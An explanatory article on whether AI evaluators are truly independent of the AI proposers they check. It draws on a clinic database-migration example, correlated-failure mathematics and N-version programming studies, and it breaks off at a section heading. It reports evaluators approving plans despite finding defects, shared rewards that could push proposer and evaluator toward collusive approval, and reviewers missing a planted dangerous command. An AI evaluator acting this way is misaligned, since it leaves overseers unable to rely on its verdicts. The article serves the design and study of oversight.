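# Independence between AI proposers and AI evaluators

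## What separating proposer and evaluator is meant to achieve

Some AI systems divide planning and acting among a proposer, which generates a plan, an answer or a program, an evaluator, which accepts or rejects it, and an executor, which carries out what the evaluator has accepted. Human institutions have long relied on this kind of role separation. For example, a company's accountants do not audit their own books. The purpose is to make a proposer usable even when nobody can vouch for every plan it produces, since a bad plan does no harm if the evaluator rejects it.

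The protection this separation gives depends on how the two components fail. An evaluator that makes the same mistakes as the proposer, or sees only what the proposer saw, will approve many of the plans it is meant to stop.

For example, a clinic might want to move its appointment records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. The proposer reads a description of both databases and writes a plan with four steps: copy the records, convert the dates to the new format, point the booking website at the new database, and delete the old one. The evaluator reads the plan and decides whether to approve it. If it does, the executor, a program with permission to change both databases, runs the steps.

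Now suppose the old database writes dates with the day first, but the conversion step reads them with the month first. An appointment on 3 April (03/04) moves to 4 March. A lenient conversion program still gets 25/04 right, because there is no twenty-fifth month, and a quick look at the results may show nothing wrong. The last step then deletes the only correct copy by Sunday night.

### Language models in the two roles

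The proposer and the evaluator are often both large language models. To make one, a developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The trained network is called the base model. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned, including any unwanted tendencies. For instance, a base model trained mostly on American text might tend to read 03/04 as 4 March.

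Developers adapt a base model to a role mainly through prompting or further training. Prompting supplies text at the time of use, such as an instruction to review database plans strictly, without changing the model's parameters. Further training adjusts the parameters, for example using documents from one field or rewards for answers that human raters prefer. Because this training starts from the base model, two components that share a base model begin with the same knowledge and gaps.

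Generation involves chance, and one prompt can yield many different plans. By default, each conversation starts from the same fixed parameters, with no record of earlier ones. In *Role Architectures* (2023), the researcher Eric Drexler says this helps keep a model's behavior predictable. Without that record, a second copy of the clinic's proposer, prompted to act as evaluator, would have no access to the first copy's reasoning unless someone passed it on, but it would still tend to read 03/04 as 4 March.

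### The open agency model

Drexler has made the fullest case for role separation as a way to use very capable AI safely. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he contrasts two pictures of such AI. In the first, a single opaque agent forms plans internally and acts on them. In the second, which he calls an open agency, people prompt diverse generative models with goals and get back diverse plans, most of which nobody uses. "Diverse, independent" mechanisms compare and evaluate the plans. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, within a schedule and a budget, while further monitoring guides revisions.

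The proposer has to produce plans in a form that other components can act on, which also lets people inspect them. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. He has large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and thinks a single agent may work perfectly well for driving a car or playing a board game. His small-scale example is travel planning, where the bounded task is making the reservations.

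Drexler (2019) described this separation in *Reframing Superintelligence*, using engineering design as an example. A system generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against objectives and constraints, and only designs that pass screening and comparison with their rivals are put into use. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the scheme as proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing, with humans choosing on the advice of AI systems. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by the researcher known as davidad, instead separates building a model of the world, using that model to plan, and acting. He has since marked the draft as largely outdated.

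Drexler describes what he hopes to gain most plainly in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where trustworthiness comes from the structure of tasks and governance, so not every component has to be reliable. He is more guarded in *The Resource Frame* (2026), where he says that such an architecture reduces risk but does not eliminate it, and leaves some failure modes unaddressed.

If the structure is to supply trust that the parts do not deserve, much depends on what "independent" means. Drexler notes, "to avoid a natural misconception", that the architecture describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them, and that large, very capable models could perform any or all of the roles. *Role Architectures* argues that dividing the work into roles would be worthwhile for the transparency and safety it offers, even if a single intelligent model could help create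 the architecture and fill every role. It adds that similar roles may need only different prompts.

So the clinic could follow the open agency diagram exactly and still use the same network as proposer and evaluator. The diagram doesn't determine whether the evaluator would catch the date error. Drexler repeatedly asks for diversity, but dividing the roles does not produce it, so a designer has to add it.

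One commenter on the essay measured the choice among proposals in bits. Even an evaluator that could pick the best of four billion plans would supply only about 32 bits of information, since 2 to the power of 32 is roughly four billion. A one-kilobyte plan has room for 8,000 bits, so nearly all of its content must come from the proposer. The commenter suggested replacing one-off selection with repeated feedback, which passes on far more of the evaluator's preferences. This is a good argument against expecting selection alone to produce excellent plans, but a weaker one against using an evaluator to block bad plans, because a veto takes only one bit. If all the clinic's candidate plans contain the date error, for example, picking the best of them leaves the error in, and only a veto helps.

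Another commenter objected that Drexler's contrast is unfair to single agents, since a developer can give a single agent a time limit and a budget too. That seems right. Such limits can make any system safer, with or without an evaluator. A separate evaluator can add to them by rejecting proposals that the proposer would have accepted on its own.

### When a separation is real

Researchers can test how real a separation is by giving the same task to the whole system and to the proposer acting alone, then checking whether they do different things, especially when the proposer's plan is bad. The separation is real only to the extent that the evaluator stops bad plans that the proposer would have carried out, however many components the system diagram shows.

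The number of rejections does not show how well an evaluator catches defects. Suppose the clinic's software supplier generates 1,000 migration plans, of which 50 are defective, and the evaluator rejects 30. If all 30 are defective, 20 bad plans get through, and the miss rate, the share of defective proposals that the evaluator accepts, is 40%. If all 30 are sound, the miss rate is 100%. The number of rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second the evaluator changes what the system does only by blocking good work.

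Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a comparison of roughly this kind in March 2026. Prithvi Rajasekaran had one Claude agent, and then a team of three, build an application for making retro video games from the same one-sentence request. In the team, a planner expanded the request into a specification, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and graded each stage. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The lone agent's application looked plausible, but its game did not respond to input. The team's game worked, though it had some flaws.

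Not all of that can be attributed to the evaluator, because the team's run also cost more than 20 times as much and had the planner's 16-feature specification to work from. In Rajasekaran's related experiments on web design, the generator and the evaluator both received the grading criteria, and even the first drafts, produced before any feedback from the evaluator, were better than those of a model without such instructions. A cleaner comparison removes only the evaluator.

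After moving to Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran simplified the system one component at a time. The evaluator had become unnecessary overhead for tasks that the newer model handled reliably alone, but it still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's abilities. An evaluator's value can therefore depend on how hard the tasks are for the model, and results on easy tasks are weak evidence of its value on hard ones.

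For an evaluator to stop a bad plan, three conditions must hold. It must be able to detect the defect. It must be disposed to reject the plan once it has detected the defect. And its verdict must bind the executor. Leaving aside lucky rejections, the chance of stopping a bad plan is the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the step before:

P(stopped) = P(detected) × P(rejected, if detected) × P(executor obeys, if rejected)

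If an evaluator detects 80% of defects and rejects 70% of the plans in which it finds one, and the executor obeys 95% of rejections, the system stops only about 53% of bad plans (0.80 × 0.70 × 0.95), even though none of the three rates looks alarming alone.

Rajasekaran's early runs show how the first two conditions fail. The evaluator tested superficially and missed subtler bugs, which is a failure of detection. On other occasions its output listed real defects, followed by reasons they did not matter much, and it approved the work. This was a failure of disposition that better testing would not have fixed. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and rewrote its prompt. After several rounds the grading seemed reasonable to him, though the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features. He also found it much easier to make a separate evaluator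 skeptical than to make a generator critical of its own work, which is a reason to separate the roles even when one model fills both.

The third condition depends on permissions and rules, whereas independence affects detection and disposition. In Anthropic's system, each grading criterion had a hard threshold, and a stage failed if any score fell below its threshold. At the clinic, the condition depends on who holds the database password. If the proposer can run the deletion step itself, the evaluator's verdict is only advice, and even a completely independent evaluator with perfect judgment has no way to block the deletion.

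### Four routes of dependence

Proposer and evaluator can depend on each other's failings, or on a common source of failure, in at least four ways.

The proposer and evaluator may share errors. Both of the clinic's components misread 03/04 as 4 March, so the evaluator finds the conversion step correct. Something similar may have happened in Rajasekaran's experiment. Users of the game maker had to create characters and images before they could fill a level, but neither the lone agent's version nor the team's showed this on screen. He attributed this to a gap in the base model's understanding of how people use products. The evaluator had the same base model as the generator, and its feedback did not fix the problem.

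The proposer and evaluator may share information. If both work from an inventory that leaves out the table of home visits, the plan will lose those appointments and the evaluator will find nothing missing. Using a very different model as the evaluator does not help if it works from the same inventory. Rajasekaran had this sort of problem in mind when he told the planner to keep technical detail out of its specification, since a mistake there would cascade into everything built on it. An evaluator that checks the code only against a mistaken specification will pass code that reproduces the mistake.

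The proposer and evaluator may share goals. Suppose the supplier trains both with a reward for migrations that finish by Monday morning. The evaluator may then detect that the plan deletes the old database too early but approve it anyway, because rejecting it would delay the migration. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists "shared histories and objectives" among the conditions that make collusion between AI systems easier. People disagree about how likely such collusion is, but a shared reward can push both components toward approval even if they don't coordinate.

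Finally, each role may rely on the other's effort. For example, the proposer may skip a trial run because a reviewer will check the plan, while the reviewer skims the plan because earlier ones were fine. The closest measurements are of human reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the agent's requests to run a command. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which it had replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time.

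The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful, and habit explains the result at least as well as trust in the agent does. Still, the separation was close to nominal even though these evaluators were human, shared no base model with the proposer and had a binding veto. When the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections were no doubt matters of taste, but they suggest that what evaluators have to judge, and how often, affects how carefully they check.

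## Random faults, systematic biases and the arithmetic of a second check

Simple probability shows how much protection a system loses when its proposer and evaluator share errors. Suppose the clinic's software supplier plans migrations for 1,000 clinics. Let p be the probability that the proposer's plan for a clinic is defective, and let q be the probability that the evaluator fails on a clinic, meaning that it would accept a defective plan for that clinic if given one. If the two kinds of failure were independent, both would happen with probability p × q. With p and q both at 10%, the proposer would write 100 defective plans and the evaluator would accept 10 of them.

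We can allow for shared errors by scoring each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both components fail, so its average is the joint failure probability. This equals the product of the two separate failure probabilities plus the covariance, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, write the joint failure probability of two programs in this form.

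The size of a covariance depends on how common failures are, so statisticians usually divide it by the two standard deviations to get the correlation, r. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a scheme for certification by several language models, defines the error correlation between two evaluators in this way. It also recommends treating r as high, up to 1, when the evaluators come from one model family and nobody has better evidence. Since a score of 0 or 1 with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), the joint failure probability is:

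P(both fail) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose the proposer and the evaluator each fail on 10% of clinics (p = q = 0.1), so the square root is 0.09. If r is 0, both fail on 1% of clinics, and the evaluator misses 10% of the bad plans. If r is 0.4, both fail on 4.6% (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09), and the evaluator misses 46%. Testing the components separately would not reveal this difference, because each one fails on 10% of clinics in both cases.

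Dividing the joint failure probability by p gives the miss rate directly:

miss rate = q + r × √(q(1 − q) × (1 − p)/p)

The same r can do much more damage when the proposer is more reliable. If the proposer errs on only 1% of clinics and the evaluator still fails on 10%, a correlation of 0.3 means that the evaluator misses more than 99% of the bad plans. Although 0.3 sounds moderate, the evaluator then provides almost no independent check. Comparing the correlations of systems with different failure rates is therefore risky. When failures are rare, r also cannot fall far below zero. With p = q = 0.1, its minimum is about −0.11, which occurs when the two components never fail together.

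### Why separate attempts fail together

The proposer's and evaluator's errors can correlate even if the two run in separate conversations and exchange nothing but the plan. Engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make flight-control software safer by having separate teams write several programs to one specification. Engineers often treat hardware failures as independent because parts wear out separately, but that assumption may not hold for programs, even when the teams writing them have never spoken to each other.

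Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that independent work does not guarantee independent failure. They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write for a specification. On any given input, some proportion t of those programs fails, and t serves as a measure of the input's difficulty. Now pick two programs at random. On that input each fails with probability t, whatever the other does, so both fail with probability t². Across all inputs, a single program fails with a probability equal to the mean of t, and two programs fail together with a probability equal to the mean of t²:

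mean of t² = (mean of t)² + variance of t

Two programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, because only then is the variance zero. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They illustrated it with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. If each condition is equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But because both coins respond to the same condition, they both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected of independent coins, even though neither affects the other.

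The probability model also applies to language models if the population is every attempt one language model might make at a task. Two fresh conversations are then two random draws from that population. Suppose 900 of the supplier's clinics have ordinary databases, on which the language model errs 2% of the time, and 100 store dates with the day first, on which it errs 82% of the time. Suppose also that an evaluator made from the same language model fails on each clinic with the same probability as the proposer. The proposer writes 18 defective plans for the ordinary clinics and 82 for the day-first clinics, so 10% of all its plans are defective.

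| Reviews by the same model | Defective plans left, ordinary clinics | Defective plans left, day-first clinics | Share of all plans | Share if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 82 | 10% | 10% |
| One | 0.36 | 67.2 | 6.8% | 1% |
| Two | 0.007 | 55.1 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Three | 0.0001 | 45.2 | 4.5% | 0.01% |

After one review, 6.8% of plans are still defective, and after three reviews 4.5% are, compared with 1% and 0.01% if errors were independent. The rates are higher because defective plans are more likely to come from difficult tasks. Day-first clinics make up 10% of clinics but produce 82% of the defective plans and over 99% of those that remain after one review. The miss rate therefore rises from 68% in the first review to 82% in the second and third.

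Programs that rarely fail can still tend to fail on the same inputs. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two programs fail together on 0.37%, compared with about 0.003% if their failures were independent. When one of the two programs fails, the other also fails about 64% of the time.

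Eckhardt and Lee considered a milder case in which no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail and the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Taking the majority output of five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independence would predict a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five needed if failures were independent. These figures were based on hypothetical assumptions, because nobody then had data on how difficulty varies. John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment with human programmers found many more joint failures than independence predicts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

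### What repetition removes

At ordinary clinics, the defects in the table are mostly random faults. The model skips a table on one attempt and includes it on the next, so a single review catches 98% of the defective plans. At day-first clinics, the defects come from a systematic bias in how the model reads dates, and each review removes only 18% of the defective plans. If the model misread those dates every time, no number of reviews would remove any.

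Most models have both random faults and systematic biases, and r measures the mixture. The variance of a single attempt's score, p(1 − p), is the sum of the average of t(1 − t), which comes from chance within each task, and the variance of t, which comes from differences between tasks. In the supplier's case, 0.09 = 0.0324 + 0.0576. For two attempts by the same model, r is the second part divided by the total, here 0.0576/0.09 = 0.64. So r is 0 if all the errors are random faults spread evenly over tasks, and 1 if the model always fails on some tasks and never on the others.

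*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) similarly splits a fixed model's error on the same task into bias and variance, and calls the share due to variance "error-incoherence". One model can have a lower error rate than another but higher error-incoherence, so a designer cannot tell from the error rate alone how much a second check by the same model will help.

In recent measurements, the systematic part is often large. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the error correlation between repeated verdicts by language models on LLMBar, a test of evaluators. Its statistical model gives each item its own probability of a correct verdict, much as Eckhardt and Lee gave each input its own difficulty. The correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 models, so a second verdict from the same model added very little on this test. For MiniMax models it was between 0.664 and 0.706,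 close to the supplier's 0.64.

Averaging K separate evaluations by one model shrinks the variance in proportion to 1/K but does not change the bias. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5% by averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one, which removed about a ninth of the errors. The paper attributes the diminishing returns to correlated biases on harder examples.

Consistency can also be mistaken for accuracy. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a language model needed 11 trials on average before its majority verdict had a 95% chance of matching its majority verdict over 50 trials. Repeating the trials shows which verdict the model tends toward, but that verdict may be wrong. A supplier who ran the evaluator 50 times for a clinic that writes dates day first would probably get a stable majority for the wrong date format.

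Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends partly on what changes between attempts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. Repeating a comparison in the same order preserves any preference for one position, but if the order is randomized, the preference sometimes helps one answer and sometimes the other, so averaging can reduce its effect.

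Ordinary software shows the same effect. A deterministic program that fails on an input always fails on it, but a slightly different input may avoid the fault. The 2001 review describes an experiment by Paul Ammann and John Knight, who reran faulty programs with small changes to the inputs that had made them fail. The programs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. For the clinic, writing a few sample dates as "3 April" in the evaluator's prompt might help more than having the evaluator review 03/04 ten more times.

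### Different methods and negative covariance

Reviewing a plan may be easier than writing it, or difficult for different clinics, though the supplier's example assumes otherwise. Someone who could not have written the conversion step might still notice that the new database has appointments on Christmas Day.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty on each task, tA and tB. The two programs still fail independently on any given task, but across all tasks:

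P(both fail) = (mean of tA) × (mean of tB) + covariance of tA and tB

When the methods are identical, the covariance becomes the variance of t, which cannot be negative. When they differ, the covariance is negative if tasks that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and two components can then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose the supplier replaces the same-model evaluator with one that runs a trial conversion and compares the result with the clinic's printed appointment diary. This evaluator fails on 11% of ordinary clinics but 1% of day-first clinics, where the errors stand out against the diary. It still fails on 10% of clinics overall, so on its own it is no more reliable than the evaluator it replaces. But the proposer and evaluator now fail together on 0.28% of clinics, compared with 1% if their failures were independent and 6.8% with the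 same-model evaluator. The miss rate falls from 68% to 2.8%.

Measurements of human reviewers show that this can happen in practice. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the same mathematics to fault finding, replacing the difficulty of an input with the probability that a method misses a particular fault. Their data came from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. After exclusions, 27 students read the code and 36 tested the programs. Littlewood and colleagues used the share of students who missed each fault to calculate what two rounds of checking would leave behind.

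| Two rounds of checking | Faults left, program 1 | Faults left, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In program 2, the covariance was negative, so using both methods worked better than it would have if their misses were independent. In program 1, the covariance was slightly positive, but using both methods still left fewer faults than repeating either one. Negative covariance therefore helps, but a second method can be worth adding without it. The kind of fault explains much of the difference between the methods. Code readers missed 70% of the faults involving labels for train routes, while testers missed 29%. On the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%.

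The data cover only 16 planted faults, and the sign of the covariance changed from one program to the other, so they give no reason to expect code reading and testing to have negatively correlated errors in general. The 2001 review questioned whether designers of real systems could justify assuming negative correlation between separately developed programs, since estimating it takes many programs built by each method. The review treated the covariance as something to measure, and the same caution applies to an AI evaluator that seems to work very differently from the proposer.

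A different method may also be less effective. If two methods are equally effective when each is used twice, using each once leaves no more faults than using either twice. This is not guaranteed when one method is much weaker. Suppose the evaluator with the diary could read only a few pages of it and failed on 70% of clinics of each kind. It would miss 70% of the bad plans, slightly more than the same-model evaluator, even though its errors would be independent of the proposer's.

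### Whether independence is a precondition

An evaluator can be useful without being independent of the proposer, and independence does not guarantee that it will be useful.

An evaluator that decides by coin toss is fully independent of every proposer. Given the supplier's 1,000 plans, it accepts about 50 of the 100 defective ones and 450 of the 900 sound ones. Its miss rate of 50% is lower than the same-model evaluator's 68%, but 10% of the plans it accepts are defective, the same share as among all 1,000. The supplier could reduce the harm just as much by running a random half of the migrations. If the same-model evaluator rejects no sound plans, only about 7% of the plans it accepts are defective. A miss rate therefore has to be read alongside the share of sound plans the evaluator rejects, because an evaluator helps to tell good plans from bad only if it rejects defective plans more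 often than sound ones.

Another evaluator might share every one of the proposer's mistakes. Its own reading of a plan never catches a defect, because it misunderstands each clinic exactly when the proposer does. But it also runs a short program that counts the appointments on Sundays, when the clinics are closed, before and after a trial conversion. If this test catches 60% of the defective plans and never rejects a sound one, the evaluator fails only on clinics where the proposer has failed too. Its error correlation with the proposer is about 0.6, yet it is far more useful than the coin.

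Nuclear engineers have relied on a similar idea at the Sizewell B power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system is complex, with about 100,000 lines of code, and the secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, asked how much a backup adds if it is simple enough that it might have no design faults. They made the worst-case assumption that a backup with any design fault fails every time the primary system does. Even then, the probability that both fail is at most the primary system's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the backup has a design fault.

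Multiplication is valid here because perfection is a fixed property of the backup. An emergency that defeats the primary system may be especially difficult, but its difficulty doesn't change the probability that the backup contains a fault. If the primary system fails once in 1,000 emergencies and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect, the probability that both fail in an emergency is at most one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby then add a term for causes common to both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value, which doubles the bound in this example.

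A short program that counts rows or dates might be perfect, which no one could plausibly claim of a language model. The common-cause term still matters, because even a perfect program that compares row counts against an inventory will not find the home visits if the inventory leaves them out.

To be useful, an evaluator has to succeed on some of the tasks where the proposer it checks fails, without rejecting too much sound work. Independence can help it do this but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Different methods or a single well-chosen test can also work.

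### Measuring misses on the proposer's own defects

The miss rate on the defects that this proposer produces therefore matters most. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) studies systems in which a primary program does the work and a checker looks for errors in its output. Engineers often describe a checker by its coverage, the share of the primary program's failures that it flags, which is 1 minus the miss rate. Popov and Strigini argue that coverage is a property of the primary program and checker together, and they call measuring a checker in isolation "suspect or meaningless". A different primary program can fail on different tasks, or produce different wrong outputs on the same tasks, so one checker can have any coverage from 0 to 100% depending on which program it checks.

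It is also easy to average detection rates incorrectly. Suppose the supplier tests the same-model evaluator separately on defective plans for each kind of clinic and finds that it catches 98% of the defects at ordinary clinics and 18% at day-first clinics. Weighting these rates by the number of clinics gives 90%, which suggests a miss rate of 10%. But 82% of the proposer's defects occur at day-first clinics. Weighting by where the defects occur gives a detection rate of about 32%, so the true miss rate is about 68%.

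For the same reason, testing an evaluator on artificial defects can be misleading. Popov and Strigini contrast two ways of adding faults to a system. Exposing a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in use produces the same kinds of fault faster, so the measured coverage should also hold in normal operation. There is no such guarantee when engineers plant typical programming errors, since the program's real faults may be quite different. Even a ranking of several products by how well they cope with planted faults may not match their ranking on real ones.

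*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) applies the same requirement to language-model evaluators. It assigns each erroneous output its own probability of acceptance and requires a test set made up of the generator's own errors. An evaluator that is excellent at catching random errors can still accept a cluster of the generator's errors almost every time. Further reviews by the same model, or by models with the same blind spots, catch few of the errors in that cluster.

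*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader, on scoring work against written criteria. On 84 of one decision model's most confident errors, the language models repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often they gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label. Some of the overlap may come from mistaken labels, which would make graders that were right look jointly wrong. The paper also selected the decision model's most confident errors, which are probably more widely shared than its other errors. Still, an estimate based only on how often the language models usually gave such answers would have been far too low.

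An evaluator's miss rate can also change when the evaluator stays the same. Suppose an update stops the supplier's proposer from making mistakes at ordinary clinics. All its remaining defects are then at day-first clinics, and the evaluator's miss rate rises from 68% to 82%. The system is still slightly safer, because the proposer writes fewer bad plans. An update can also make the system less safe. Popov and Strigini describe a repair that removes a fault the checker used to catch and introduces one it cannot detect. The proposer might then write fewer defective plans while more of them reach the executor.

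## Evidence from programs written independently to one specification

In N-version programming, the method that Eckhardt and Lee analyzed, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. A computer runs every version on each input, and a voter takes the majority output. Running three copies of one program protects against a hardware fault, but each copy has the same programming mistakes, so a different team has to write each version. If there are only two versions and they disagree, there is no majority, and the system has to stop or fall back on something else. Swedish State Railways used such a pair around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the two programs gave different results.

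Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the procedure that his group at UCLA had developed since 1975. The programming teams may not talk to one another. They send every question in writing to a coordinating team, which keeps a record in case two versions are later found to have the same fault. The method assumes that independent work greatly reduces the chance of identical faults, which he calls its "fundamental conjecture". He also warned that gaps and ambiguities in the specification could lead otherwise independent teams to make related mistakes.

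### Twenty-seven student programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a simple anti-missile program from the same specification. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

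Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Each student got a different set, because a common set could have filtered out faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values per input with those of a reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs. Distance between the programmers didn't prevent shared failures. One Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that caused a Virginia program to fail, although the two would probably have shared no failures by chance.

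Avizienis and his former students objected that the programs came from a casual classroom process, with too little testing and no proper rules for communication. They cited their own flight-control experiment, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their teams had been just as isolated and that Avizienis's group at UCLA had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed together. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the UCLA group's, had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

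The critics had a better case about the size of the problem. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that a later flight-control experiment with stricter procedures and more testing produced fewer shared faults. He also thinks the anti-missile task may be close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with a logical "or", so one true condition can hide errors in the others. When no condition is true, hidden errors in several programs can show up together, even if the errors are unrelated.

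Knight and Leveson concluded only that the programs did not fail independently on this task, so reliability calculations that assume independence may be far too optimistic. Their data show that voting still helped, and they did not claim it was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a vote among three of the programs failed, on average, 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often.

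### The same task for coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents, which are systems that let a language model write, run and revise code. They combined five such systems with 23 models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

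| | Student programmers | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 127 | 115.36 |
| Mean failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387.44 |
| Mean failures per million, vote of three | about 37 | 130.99 |
| Same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

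The agents' programs were better individually, but voting helped them less. Voting cut the mean number of failures threefold for the agents' programs and 19-fold for the students', and an average trio of student programs failed less often than an average trio of agent programs. The experiments used different random inputs and reference programs, so small differences between the columns mean little, but the difference in how much voting helped is large.

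This is because many of the agents' programs failed in exactly the same way. Among the 21 programs that failed at all, 121 pairs had identical lists of failures. That is possible only if 16 of the programs all failed on the same inputs and two others matched each other. The 16 programs failed on 419 inputs and included programs in all three languages. About a quarter of all possible trios contain at least two of the 16, and in those trios the wrong answer wins the vote on all 419 inputs.

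Even the threefold improvement depends heavily on one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures instead of 387.44. Voting is good at correcting such a program because the other two rarely fail on the same inputs. It helped less with the common mistake, and the share of systems with no failures rose only from 56% for single programs to 68% for trios.

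The same bad program lowers the overall ratio of observed to expected joint failures, which is 3.7. It fails so often that many of its failures would coincide with those of other programs by chance, and it accounts for roughly three quarters of the 115.36 expected joint failures. Among the Rust programs alone, Ron and colleagues found 419 joint failures, where about five would be expected if the programs failed independently.

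### Hard requirements and ambiguous ones

Most of the agents' failing programs got the same geometry wrong. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, yet a circle of radius 5 centered on (5, 0) covers all three points. If the given radius is 6, such a program wrongly returns "no".

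This requirement was clear but easy to get wrong, although the paper's conclusion attributes the shared faults to weaknesses in the specification. The paper identifies a real ambiguity in only two other conditions, which concern angles. A program can test an angle directly or test the angle on the other side. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but the specification required programmers to compare numbers with limited precision, which makes the methods give different answers in borderline cases.

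Four of the students in 1986 made a similar mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Knight and Leveson blamed this on a poor understanding of numerical analysis. They thought none of the shared faults came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. Whether such a case counts as an ambiguity in the specification or a programmer's error depends on how much a specification should explain.

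Programs can also fail on the same input without containing the same mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the students' programs and found that the same unusual inputs triggered apparently different logical errors. Some inputs are difficult to handle in several parts of a solution, so two programmers can make mistakes in different parts and both programs can fail on those inputs.

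In other experiments, shared faults came mainly from the specification. Bishop describes a German reactor protection project in which only 12 of the initial 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 were related to the specification. Testing tends to catch coding slips, but the tests may be based on the same misreading of the specification as the program. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs with seven kinds of shared fault. Only two of the seven were difficult to detect, and ambiguities in the specification had caused both.

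The distinction affects what a designer should do. If the clinic's description of its old database does not say whether the day or the month comes first, two separate authors may both assume the month, and adding one sentence to the description fixes the problem for both. The problem with the circles did not come from a missing sentence, so a designer would need an author who knows the geometry or a test with points like those above.

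### Changing the model, the language and the prompt

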